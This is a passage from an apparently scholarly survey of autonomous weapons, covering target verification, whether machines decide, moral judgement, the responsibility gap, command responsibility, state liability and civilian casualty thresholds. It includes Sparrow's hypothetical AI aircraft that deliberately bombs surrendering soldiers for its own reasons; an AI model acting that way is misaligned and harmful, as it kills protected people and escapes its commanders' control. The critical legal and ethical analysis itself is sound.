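Sari concludes that the duty to verify a target under Article 57 applies to the particular object, because someone can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle ahead is a launcher or a lorry. Verification has four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, classifying the object in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was checked. A commander can classify tanks as lawful targets before launch but cannot confirm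 the identity of a tank that nobody has found, so the duty continues after the weapon is activated.

This conflicts with the ICRC's position that the commander must judge every strike at launch because machines cannot make legal judgements. Sari argues that this position, applied consistently, would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. Sari would let a machine do parts of the verification if it meets the standard the law demands of people. But if a person could feasibly check the target with more confidence, the duty to do everything feasible requires involving them, other things being equal.

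The ICRC could answer that a commander can pick a place where anything matching the profile is bound to be a lawful target. In a desert with no civilian vehicles, the commander has little left to verify. But where tanks and tractors share the roads, Sari is right that approving a class of targets cannot include checking each one.

### Robillard's claim that only people decide

The philosopher Michael Robillard would object to the idea that the Harpy decides anything. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) and a shorter piece, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), set out his argument:

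1. An autonomous weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or it is not. Such an agent can guide itself by moral reasons, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests of its own.
2. If it is an agent, its decisions are its own. In that case, making it fight a war for people, or switching it off, might seriously wrong it.
3. If it is not an agent, it only carries out decision procedures that people have designed and put into use.
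4. It makes no moral difference whether such procedures run as software or in an office building full of workers.

Robillard thinks the third step describes autonomous weapons, though he admits he could be wrong. On that view there are "no killer robots, just us". Erich Riesen, who argued on the Blog of the APA against banning autonomous weapons, similarly holds that people give near-future ones their goals.

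Robillard argues persuasively against the view that a weapon can be enough of an agent to take a decision away from its commander but not enough of one to be responsible for it. But it doesn't follow that people decide everything the weapon does. In the decimation, the general did not choose which men would die, even though the lots were not agents. Robillard comes close to admitting this. He accepts that what a weapon does may not match the intentions of anyone who built or used it, which he attributes to the blind spots of any collective effort. His critics can reply that these blind spots are what they object to when the result is a death.

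The office building is also a poor comparison because its workers could notice that a file described the wrong house, and they could complain or resign. If they all followed the rulebook without thinking, the office would be as worrying as the weapon. Moving a procedure from people into software matters to the extent that the people did more than follow it.

Robillard's view is most plausible if people can make real decisions about situations that have not yet arisen. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons, similar to the advance care directive in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would authorise a weapon's future actions after slow deliberation with experts, having first rehearsed with the system in exercises and simulations. The simulations would slow down fast events so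 that people could work through each choice, and speed up slow ones to keep them attentive.

This would make the authorisation much more of a decision than a signature on a map. But unlike a patient, who decides about their own body, a commander decides about other people's deaths. A doctor at the bedside can also ask whether the directive fits a situation the patient did not foresee. Devitt's medical model still depends on a person in the doctor's position, and an autonomous weapon out of contact has no such person.

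### Moral judgement and the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Jay Strawser think a machine that kills would lack something essential even if it were very accurate. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) gives their first argument as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles.
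2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise draws on John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgement responds to the details of each case and does not rely on general principles at all. Even written law is hard to apply by rule. In *LAWS and the Law*, a paper from the US military academy at West Point, Schieman names three difficulties for machines: the variety of rules, shifts in the meaning of words, and the need to reason about a situation as a whole. The word "excessive" in the proportionality rule illustrates all three.

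Philosophical Disquisitions challenges the first premise, arguing that a program can learn from a large set of examples without anyone writing down the principles behind them. This reply has become stronger since 2015, because learning from examples is now the usual way to build AI systems. A machine therefore does not need a complete code, but one trained on familiar cases may still respond badly to the unfamiliar ones that McDowell had in mind.

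Another reply is that the conclusion is correct but doesn't settle whether to use the weapon. Suppose a soldier with sound moral judgement picks a wrong target 20 percent of the time because they are slow and get facts wrong, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 percent of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that machines might make fewer factual and practical mistakes, and they grant that this reply has some force.

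The argument also depends on the weapon having a moral judgement to make. If a commander has established that every submarine in a closed stretch of sea is an enemy warship, and no surface ships are about, a mine that attacks submarines needs only to recognise them, because the commander has already made the moral judgement. In a town, many moral questions remain open at launch, so a weapon that cannot judge them is a serious problem. The first argument is therefore stronger when the authorisation leaves more of these questions open.

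The second argument would apply even if the machine always picked the same targets as a good soldier. Just war theory, the philosophy of when and how people may fight, traditionally requires a right intention. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group, but who kills only lawful targets. They also imagine a sociopath who obeys every rule but cannot treat moral considerations as reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to war. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it kills without any moral reason.

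Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies that real soldiers do not always act for good reasons. He would rather deploy a weapon that cannot act for a bad reason than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for a good one. On the question of reasons alone, he would prefer only ideal soldiers to the machine. His ranking treats some risk of acting for bad reasons as worse than the certainty of acting for none. Purves and his colleagues could reject that, since they object to the sociopath because he lacks moral reasons, not because he has bad ones.

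Robillard makes a more fundamental objection, arguing that it is incoherent for Purves and his colleagues to treat the weapon as making real decisions without being responsible for them. If the weapon is a tool, it has no reasons of its own, just as a bullet has none, and the reasons that matter are those of the person who launched it. A commander may have excellent reasons for destroying the tanks in the box.

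A comparison with mines suggests that Robillard is right about this. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that their objection applies to a "smart" mine that picks out soldiers but not to an ordinary mine that blows up anyone, because in their view only the smart mine chooses whom to kill. They add that other considerations, such as the civilians the smart mine would spare, can outweigh this objection. But it is odd that adding a sensor to protect civilians should create a new moral objection. The oddity disappears if the smart mine doesn't choose anyone and merely carries out a more careful order.

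Robert Sparrow's version of the dignity argument faces the same difficulty. In *Robots and respect*, he says that the argument in its strongest form succeeds only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool its commanders use to kill, what counts as respect for the enemy is essentially a matter of convention. Conventions can matter a great deal, as the rules on treating the dead do, but states can agree to change them.

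### What a human executor adds

In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), Leveringhaus describes autonomous weapons as only carrying out decisions that people have made. He still wants people to do the killing, because autonomous weapons replace human agency in war with artificial agency. The sniper is the clearest test of this view because the sniper's order already names the victim, so if a person adds anything by carrying it out, it cannot be the choice of whom to kill.

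A killing by a sniper requires the cooperation of both the officer who orders it and the sniper, who can refuse to fire. This matters most when the order is criminal. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers, some of them on a lieutenant's direct orders. Some soldiers refused to fire, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed his aircraft to protect villagers from his own side. But many others fired, so the need for a soldier's cooperation does not reliably protect people from criminal orders.

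A final chance to refuse also matters less when an attack has passed through a long targeting process. Analysts, lawyers and planners have already had chances to object, and an autonomous weapon removes only the last person who could. A small group that plans and launches its own attacks has far fewer people who might refuse. Losing that last person is therefore more dangerous in a militia, or in an army whose leaders have driven out dissenters, than in the NATO process that Roorda describes.

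A person carrying out an order can also notice surrender. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking people who clearly express an intention to surrender, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Suppose a man drops his rifle and raises his hands in front of a soldier ordered to hold a street. The order contains no exception for him, but the soldier should understand that it does not cover him. Orders depend on many such unstated exceptions, which people infer from their knowledge of the law and the order's purpose. A target profile contains only the exceptions that somebody thought of and that sensors can detect.

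How much an autonomous weapon's inability to recognise surrender matters depends on which weapon it replaces. A bomber crew at high altitude cannot see raised hands either, and the law does not forbid bombing for that reason. Replacing artillery with an autonomous weapon might not meaningfully reduce the enemy's opportunity to surrender, but replacing infantry would reduce it considerably. The Harpy aborts its attack if the target radar stops transmitting before impact. This faintly resembles an exception for surrender, because the radar crew can save itself by switching off, but the weapon cannot detect whether the crew has given up or is hiding.

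### Who can cancel an attack after launch

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. Someone can fulfil this duty as long as the attack can still be stopped. For example, a sniper can lower the rifle at any time before firing, and an operator with a working link can recall a loitering munition minutes before it strikes.

The treaty's history helps explain this duty. According to Sari, the ICRC's commentary on the 1973 draft distinguished those who launch an attack from those who plan it, because earlier observations might prove partly wrong and circumstances might have changed profoundly. The drafters expected someone closer to the event to correct the plan. Sari also cites the British military manual, which places responsibility for precautions on anyone with discretion over how an attack proceeds, from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers.

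After the point of no return, no person has that discretion. The weapon cannot hold the duty to cancel an attack, because the law imposes obligations on people. So with a tank hunter, for hours there may be nobody who could carry out that duty.

If the duty lapsed at launch, a commander could avoid it by choosing a weapon that nobody can recall. The duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm partly closes this loophole, because it favours a weapon with a reliable link where one would do the job and spare civilians. If jamming makes a link impossible, the commander has to consider before launch what might go wrong when nobody can intervene.

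For duties that depend on knowing the actual target, such as proportionality, Sari describes three ways to comply after activation. The weapon can send its information back to a person, who makes the judgement, but this slows the attack. The weapon can make the judgement itself, which Sari considers beyond current AI. Or its designers can make it break off the attack whenever it detects a risk of civilian harm, so that no proportionality judgement is needed. The last way is the most cautious, but it works only if the weapon detects the civilians. It would also severely limit the weapon's usefulness, and avoiding all damage to civilian buildings would be hard.

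Autonomy and the inability to stop a weapon after launch are separate problems. An operator supervising a loitering munition that picks its own targets can still stop it, but it may be impossible to stop a simple rocket once it has been launched at a fixed building, even though the rocket selects nothing. A weapon that picks its own targets and cannot be stopped is worse than either, because new facts about the target emerge after launch and no person can act on them.

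### Targets, bystanders and mistaken victims

Whether authorising an attack amounts to deciding on it depends largely on whether the commander would have approved every attack the order allowed, if shown each one. If so, the weapon settles mostly details. If not, the order permitted killings that the commander would have forbidden, and a person or a tighter limit should have prevented them.

The distinction between authorising and executing an attack therefore supports less than either side sometimes wants. It is a reason to require human judgement, or much narrower orders, where the facts of each attack could change the decision. It does not make the machine the real decider, and it does not excuse commanders for attacks that fit their orders. It is also not an objection to every weapon that leaves some details open, since nearly all weapons do.

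The question has different answers for targets and bystanders. Many philosophers distinguish deaths that a person intends, as a goal or as a means to one, from deaths that the person foresees but does not aim at. Killing enemy soldiers in order to stop them fighting belongs to the first kind, and the deaths of the family beside the ammunition depot belong to the second. (A commander might claim to aim only at the tank and not at its crew. That seems strained when the weapon will almost certainly kill the people inside, but the law does not depend on it, since the crew are lawful targets too.)

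It usually makes little difference to the commander which tank in the box the weapon finds first. The crews are all enemy soldiers, and the commander would have approved an attack on any of them unless they were surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. According to the dignity argument, the commander still owed each crew separate consideration, but this does not show that the commander would have decided differently.

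Nobody selects the bystanders in any lawful attack, so one might expect it to matter less who or what carries the attack out. In fact it matters more, because the danger to them depends on exactly where and when the weapon strikes. Suppose the box holds ten tanks, and the weapon is equally likely to attack any one of them. Nine stand in open country with no civilians nearby. The tenth is beside a market, where an attack would probably kill eight people. The expected number of civilian deaths is

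(9 × 0 + 1 × 8) ÷ 10 = 0.8

A commander might accept an average of 0.8 deaths for destroying a tank but consider eight deaths excessive. Approving the search based on the average would permit an attack that the commander would have refused on seeing the market. A pilot who found the tank there could wait for it to move or attack a different one. An autonomous weapon will attack it unless the weapon's limits exclude the market or it can detect the crowd and break off.

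The law gives little support to averaging of this kind. On the ICRC's reading, each strike is a separate attack, so the commander must expect each one to be proportionate. Sari reaches a similar result by arguing that nobody can weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage without knowing the actual target and its surroundings. Some moral defences of autonomous weapons also rule out averaging. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) bases its defence on a "non-aggregative" account of rights, in which gains for some people do not simply cancel out wrongs to others. Anyone who accepts that account should not let nine safe attacks make up for one at the market.

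A third group of victims fits neither category. Suppose the weapon misidentifies a family's van as a tank and attacks it. The commander did not intend the family's deaths, because the order covered only tanks. Nor were the deaths a side effect of destroying a tank, because there was no tank. A sniper who mistakes a farmer for a fighter still decides to shoot that man, but no person made any decision about the family in the van. By launching the weapon, the commander accepted a risk that it would kill someone by mistake.

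## Who answers for a wrongful death

The relatives of the family in the van will want to know why the family died and who is to blame. If a soldier had shot them, investigators could ask what the soldier saw and why they fired. If an autonomous weapon killed them, no person chose to fire at the van, and the commander may have learned of it only afterwards. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name, the responsibility gap. It exists when a machine causes a wrong for which no person can fairly be held to account.

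*Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* defines accountability as a duty to explain one's action to a forum, such as a court or an inquiry, but holding someone to account can also mean blaming them, convicting them of a crime or making them pay compensation. A person may owe an explanation without deserving blame, or deserve blame without having committed a crime, and a government may owe compensation for a death that was no individual's fault. Whether there is an accountability gap depends partly on which of these the victim's relatives are asking for.

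### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft recognises the surrender and attacks deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or to frighten other enemy troops. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

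The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience may do things they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander chose to use the aircraft, but if it picks its own targets, the commander's orders do not determine what it does. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and an army would gain nothing morally by risking it in place of a soldier.

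Sparrow finds the same problem with child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

Sparrow thinks this matters because a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that would typically leave nobody responsible. An army could declare the commander responsible, but that would be unfair, so using such weapons wrongs either the victims or the commander.

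Sparrow's argument does not cover the family in the van. He concedes that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where shells may land off target but the officer who ordered the fire remains responsible. He thought this was true of the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007, and it seems equally true of a tank-hunting weapon that mistakes a van for a tank, since it has misidentified a target without adopting any aim of its own. His argument is about machines that form and revise their own goals, and neither the Patriot shootdowns nor the drone deaths in Zaporizhzhia involved one.

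### Blame for taking the risk

Simpson and Müller think the argument fails even for very sophisticated machines. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children and made them fight in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Simpson and Müller find it obvious that he and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children committed. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, much like letting a learner drive alone.

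This reply is convincing when the commander has reason to distrust the weapon, but it does not cover a commander who launches a thoroughly tested weapon that then kills the wrong people. For that case, Simpson and Müller use a "tolerance level", the reliability a system ought to have given its cost, its value and the harm it could do.

One proposal compares blame for a wrongful death to blame for a bridge collapse. If someone drove a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood swept away a sound bridge, nobody is to blame, because building one strong enough to survive would have wasted money needed elsewhere. For weapons, public authorities would set the required reliability, engineers would have to achieve it, and commanders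 would have to stay within the approved conditions of use. Anyone who failed in their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Even if everyone did their part, a few civilians might still die, and nobody would be to blame.

Simpson and Müller therefore accept a gap of their own, though only for weapons that meet their conditions on the risk to civilians. They point out that one patient's hallucinations do not show that a drug is below standard if the standard allows them in one patient in a thousand. By the same reasoning, whether the deaths in the van are anyone's fault could depend on how many other families the same model of weapon has killed. The relatives would probably find that a poor answer. But Simpson and Müller also think the drug's maker may owe compensation even when it is not to blame, which suggests that the relatives might be owed compensation too.

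Another reply is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, and propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. A general who accepted this responsibility would have a strong reason to insist on tests and tight limits. But if the general did everything right, punishing them would be unfair even though they had volunteered, because accepting blame doesn't make someone deserve it. The proposal works better as a way to decide who must explain a death, resign or apologise.

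### Himmelreich on control

Sparrow's case for excusing the commander relies on the claim that the commander did not control what the machine did. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control, and asks what exactly a commander controls. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order they can give such that:

- if they gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations
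- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound controls the bombing. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon to hunt tanks does not control whether it hits a particular van, because in a similar situation it might have hit something else or nothing. But the commander does control the broader outcome that the weapon is searching and may hit something, because without the order there would be no such risk.

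Himmelreich compares this to a killer who has two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which victim dies, but that is no excuse. Since most commanders have better intentions than this killer, he adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber. The climber and one of the rescuers die. The commander must explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, even if it was the right one. Whether the commander also deserves blame depends on things like the evidence available, the duties of the role, and whether the decision was reckless or negligent.

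He doubts that commanders could plead ignorance instead. Everyone knows that weapons and soldiers sometimes hit the wrong target, and armies test new weapons and tell commanders how often they fail.

The broader outcome is little more than the launch itself, since it includes flights on which the weapon hits nothing. Himmelreich accepts that, strictly speaking, the commander answers for taking a risk and not for this particular killing. Two commanders who launch identical weapons with equal care therefore answer for the same thing, even if only one weapon kills a family. This fits the legal rule that judges commanders by what they could reasonably expect at the time. It also means that the size of the risk matters. With the tank hunter's illustrative figures, a commander could probably justify accepting a 2.5 percent chance of a wrongful attack to destroy an armoured unit, but would struggle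 to justify accepting a 33 percent chance to destroy a single tank.

Some philosophers would hold the commander responsible for the deaths themselves. They trace responsibility to an earlier choice, as people do with a drunk driver who could not control the car when it crashed but could have decided not to drink. The comparison fits a reckless commander better than a careful one, who is more like a driver who set off sober. Himmelreich leaves open how unlikely an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk the commander accepted. That question is hardest to answer when a weapon fails in a way that no test had revealed.

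### Command responsibility

Some lawyers hope to fill the gap with command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for crimes they let their subordinates commit. The ICRC, in *Command responsibility and failure to act*, distinguishes this from the direct liability of a commander who orders a crime. Courts developed the doctrine in trials after the Second World War, and versions of it appear in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and in Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC).

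The table lists what a prosecutor must show when a soldier murders prisoners and when an autonomous weapon kills them.

| Element | The soldier's captain | The weapon's commander |
|---|---|---|
| A superior with effective control over a subordinate | Can give the soldier orders and discipline them | Can restrict or withdraw the weapon, but not discipline it |
| A crime by the subordinate | The soldier meant to kill prisoners | The weapon has no intentions, so it commits no crime |
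| The superior knew, or should have known | Had heard of earlier murders | Had seen reports of earlier errors |
| The superior failed to prevent or punish | Neither stopped the soldier nor reported them | Could have grounded the weapon, but could never have punished it |

*A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) concludes that the doctrine of command responsibility does not apply between a person and a weapon. The doctrine requires effective control, which means the practical ability to prevent crimes, punish them or refer them to the authorities. Courts look for evidence of this control in powers such as promoting, disciplining and investigating people. The lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias disagree. They point out that a commander can direct or withdraw an autonomous weapon much as they would a soldier. They also argue that the weapon does not need a guilty mind, because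 a superior can be liable even if the soldier who did the killing has an excuse, such as mental incapacity.

Spadaro replies that armies direct and withdraw all their weapons, yet nobody calls those weapons subordinates. Legal excuses are also exceptions for individual people, whereas no machine could ever form a criminal intention. If one dropped the duty to punish and considered only whether the commander failed to prevent the killing, the charge would amount to careless use of a weapon, and a prosecutor could more sensibly bring that charge directly. Rulings collected by the Case Matrix Network give this narrower test some support, since they hold that punishing a crime afterwards does not make up for failing to prevent it.

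The doctrine still applies between people. If an operator deliberately sends autonomous weapons against civilians, a superior who knows and does nothing can be guilty. The doctrine can also guide weapon design. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposed that meaningful human control should mean the control a responsible commander needs. Commanders would have to be able to understand what the weapon can do, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate anything unexpected.

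### Launching recklessly

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon is carrying out an attack, so a prosecutor does not need to find a guilty subordinate. Someone who uses the weapon to massacre villagers is as guilty as if they had used a rifle. The difficult cases are mistakes, where much depends on the commander's state of mind.

A commander is reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk without good reason, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over attacks on civilians in besieged Sarajevo. It held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence cannot. The ICC's general rule is stricter, requiring that the accused intend the result or know that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Many lawyers think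 this excludes recklessness. A commander who knowingly ran a one-in-three risk of attacking a civilian vehicle, for a trivial gain, might therefore be guilty by the tribunal's standard but not by the ICC's.

A commander who had never read the test reports would probably be negligent. That would not be an international crime by either standard, though national law can still punish it, as American military law punishes neglect of duty. A commander who took every reasonable care should not be guilty of anything. Spadaro quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who thinks it would be unjust to convict commanders for a weapon's actions when they can neither predict nor punish them.

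Even when someone has been careless, it may be hard to show who. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* says that existing law is hard to apply partly because it is difficult to trace who programmed, activated or authorised an attack. Knowledge can also be divided among people. Suppose the programmers know that the weapon confuses vans with tanks in heavy rain, the planners know that rain is coming, and the commander knows neither. Together they have enough information to stop the attack, but none of them is reckless. This can happen even if the machine has no goals of its own, and an army can reduce the risk by making particular people responsible for passing on warnings. Logs of who set each zone and limit, as in Carey's plan, would help investigators find out who failed to pass on a warning.

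### When the state answers

A state can be responsible for a wrongful death even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* describes state responsibility as complementary to individual liability, so a government cannot protect a reckless commander by paying the victims.

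The state is liable only if there was a violation. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warned on the ICRC's blog in 2023 that violations will be hard to identify until states clarify what the law requires of those who develop and use autonomous weapons. If the commander took all feasible precautions and the weapon hit the van anyway, the state may have broken no rule and owe nothing.

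Governments sometimes pay without admitting a violation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without accepting legal liability. Crootof proposes "war torts", which would make such payments depend less on goodwill by holding states liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual was at fault. This would help the relatives in the van case financially, but it would not by itself give them the reasons Sparrow thinks they deserve. The state would also have to investigate and publish its findings.

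### Is the gap new?

Several of the best-known attacks on the wrong target ended with little or no punishment, so it is less clear that replacing people with machines would reduce accountability. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the US military disciplined 16 people, with penalties including reprimands and removal from command. It brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had known they were attacking a hospital. It punished nobody for the Kabul drone strike, which the Pentagon attributed to a breakdown in process and not to negligence. Nobody was punished over Flight 655 either, and the captain of the *Vincennes* later received a medal for his period in command.

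Even deliberate killings can go largely unpunished. Courts martial convicted only one man, Lieutenant William Calley, for the massacre at My Lai. He spent about three and a half years in confinement, mostly under house arrest. His captain, Ernest Medina, was acquitted.

These cases show that a person's approval of a strike does not guarantee that anyone will answer for it. They do not show how often armies punish wrongful killings, because they are famous partly for the outrage their outcomes caused. Sparrow could reply that his condition requires only that someone *can* fairly bear responsibility, whether or not an army enforces it. At My Lai there were guilty people whom the courts failed to convict, whereas his bomber would leave nobody to convict. This reply saves his argument in principle, but he also warns that wars would become much worse if nobody could identify and prosecute those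 responsible. That warning is weaker if prosecutions are already rare.

Knowledge was also divided among different people in the Kunduz and Kabul strikes, so autonomous weapons did not create that problem, though they may make it worse. Investigators could at least ask the Kunduz crew why they chose that building.

### Commanders' duties in recent military writing

Some military writers deny that machines have to leave a gap in responsibility. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published in May 2026 by a US Defense Department institute, Filler argues that any gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. Commanders can delegate the execution of an attack, but not responsibility for it. Filler compares them to a navy captain who is asleep when negligence causes her ship to collide. The navy may remove her from command because she was responsible for building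 a crew that could sail safely without her.

This comparison partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness. Imprisoning an officer for something they could not control is unjust, but an army can remove someone from command without finding them guilty of a crime, if it is willing to, which it was not after Kabul. Filler also warns that detailed computer records show how a system reached its output without making anyone answer for the result, and that leaders may use such systems as a "moral car wash". But Filler thinks commanders can also be at fault for avoiding AI. If they choose a predictable but less discriminating human process over a more precise, tightly constrained but less proven system, they accept foreseeable harm that they could have avoided.

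To judge whether a commander was negligent, a court or an inquiry needs to know what a careful commander would have done. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, faults Australia for publishing no such standard for officers who approve strikes recommended by AI. It suggests that units write their own procedures. Before approving a strike, the commander would hear which model recommended it, the model's confidence level and the source of its data. Staff would flag doubtful data, a second officer would have to approve the riskiest strikes, and a lawyer would work through five set questions. The unit would keep a record of each strike for later review.

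These procedures are for decision-support systems, but commanders who launch autonomous weapons need a standard just as much. A checklist would help an inquiry identify someone who skipped a step. It could also protect an officer who completed every step without thinking, which is the kind of box-ticking Filler fears.

### Whom people blame

Whom people blame is a separate question from who deserves blame, and few experiments have studied it for autonomous weapons. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) asked participants to judge a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone that had to choose between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, and cancelling the strike, which might allow a terrorist attack. In all three cases, most participants thought the missile should be launched. But they assigned blame differently to the human and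 the machines, apparently because they were less inclined to see a machine as part of a chain of command that could justify its decision.

Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone flown by a person. If people see the weapon as the one that acted, they might blame its commander less, but the study did not measure blame. A more direct experiment would give different groups the same account of the deaths in the van, including the commander's orders and precautions, and vary only whether a soldier or an autonomous weapon mistook the van for a tank. Participants could then divide the blame among the commander, the programmers, the government and the soldier or weapon.

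## Who sets the number of civilian deaths to accept

An army can also kill civilians without anyone having made a mistake. In the strike on the ammunition depot, analysts expected two deaths in the house across the road. A higher authority had set how many expected deaths the commander could accept without asking permission. The commander weighed the two deaths against the value of the depot and accepted them. Software could do some of this work, but someone would still have to specify what a depot is worth and how much a death counts.

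### How analysts reach a figure

Methods differ between forces, but a collateral damage estimate usually involves these steps:

1. Analysts mark the aim point and check which buildings nearby are civilian.
2. They draw a circle around it, as wide as the weapon's blast and fragments could reach, with an allowance for a miss.
3. If civilian buildings lie inside the circle, planners try a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse, a different aim point or another time of day.
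4. If some buildings still lie inside, analysts estimate how many people will be in each. They use surveillance if they have it, and otherwise typical figures for that kind of building by day and by night.
5. They multiply the number of people by the share they expect the weapon to kill, and add up the results.

Suppose five people sleep in the house by the depot, and the weapon would kill about 40 percent of the people in such a building. The estimate is 5 × 0.4 = 2 deaths. At noon, when only one of them is home, it falls to 0.4. If three relatives are staying the night and the analysts don't know, they will still estimate 2 deaths when the figure should be 3.2.

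The estimate is an average, so very different risks can produce the same figure. An estimate of two deaths could mean that each of the five people has a separate 40 percent chance of dying, or that there is a 40 percent chance the house collapses and kills all five, and otherwise nobody dies. The figure also leaves out passers-by and secondary explosions, as Huntley explained.

### What a threshold settles

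A civilian casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes the American version, based on work by the lawyer Gregory McNeal, who pieced it together from leaked documents and testimony. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, the strike went to the secretary of defense or the president. The threshold was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and reportedly 35 for strikes in towns in Afghanistan in 2008.

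These numbers determine who has to approve a strike, but Drinkall notes that the threshold is not a legal standard. A strike on one sentry that is expected to kill two civilians is far below the threshold of 30, but those deaths may well be excessive. A strike expected to kill 40 civilians might be lawful if it would stop an imminent attack on a city, although a local commander could not approve it.

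Requiring higher approval also does not guarantee that any strikes will be refused. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes above the threshold in Iraq, and that the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had approved all of them. Perhaps commanders proposed only strikes with a very strong case.

The United States later tightened the limits in some cases and loosened them in others. In 2013 President Obama's guidance for strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that no civilians would be hurt or killed. In 2016 officials told USA Today that the Pentagon had given the general leading the war against Islamic State more power to approve strikes that endangered civilians. Such decisions had previously gone to a higher headquarters. The officials said the rules now allowed up to ten civilian deaths in some areas. The law of proportionality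 did not change during this time. Drinkall warns against treating such figures as evidence of moral change, because thresholds vary with the place, the period and the mission.

A threshold that applies to each strike does not limit the total. A local commander with a threshold of 30 could approve ten strikes expected to kill 29 people each, and nobody more senior would have to consider the 290 expected deaths. Planners who want to avoid delay also have an incentive to lower an estimate from 31 to 29. This does some good if they choose a smaller bomb, but it makes the estimate less reliable if they merely assume that fewer people are at home.

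### Do experts agree on what is excessive?

Below the threshold, civilians' protection depends on what the commander judges excessive. *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment on whether people who ought to understand the rule apply it in the same way. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

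Participants read about two planned or completed attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. They learned that no less harmful attack would achieve the same result. Those who considered the target legitimate could say that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or permissible up to a number they had to name. They could also say they had no reasoned answer.

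Most of the academics and officers named a number, while the public split fairly evenly among the three positions. The table shows the numbers people gave. The middle half leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

| Group | Headquarters: median | Middle half | Air base: median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
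| Public | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

Even leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of answers, some academics would accept ten times as many deaths at the headquarters as others. A few very high answers raised the academics' average to 2,027 deaths.
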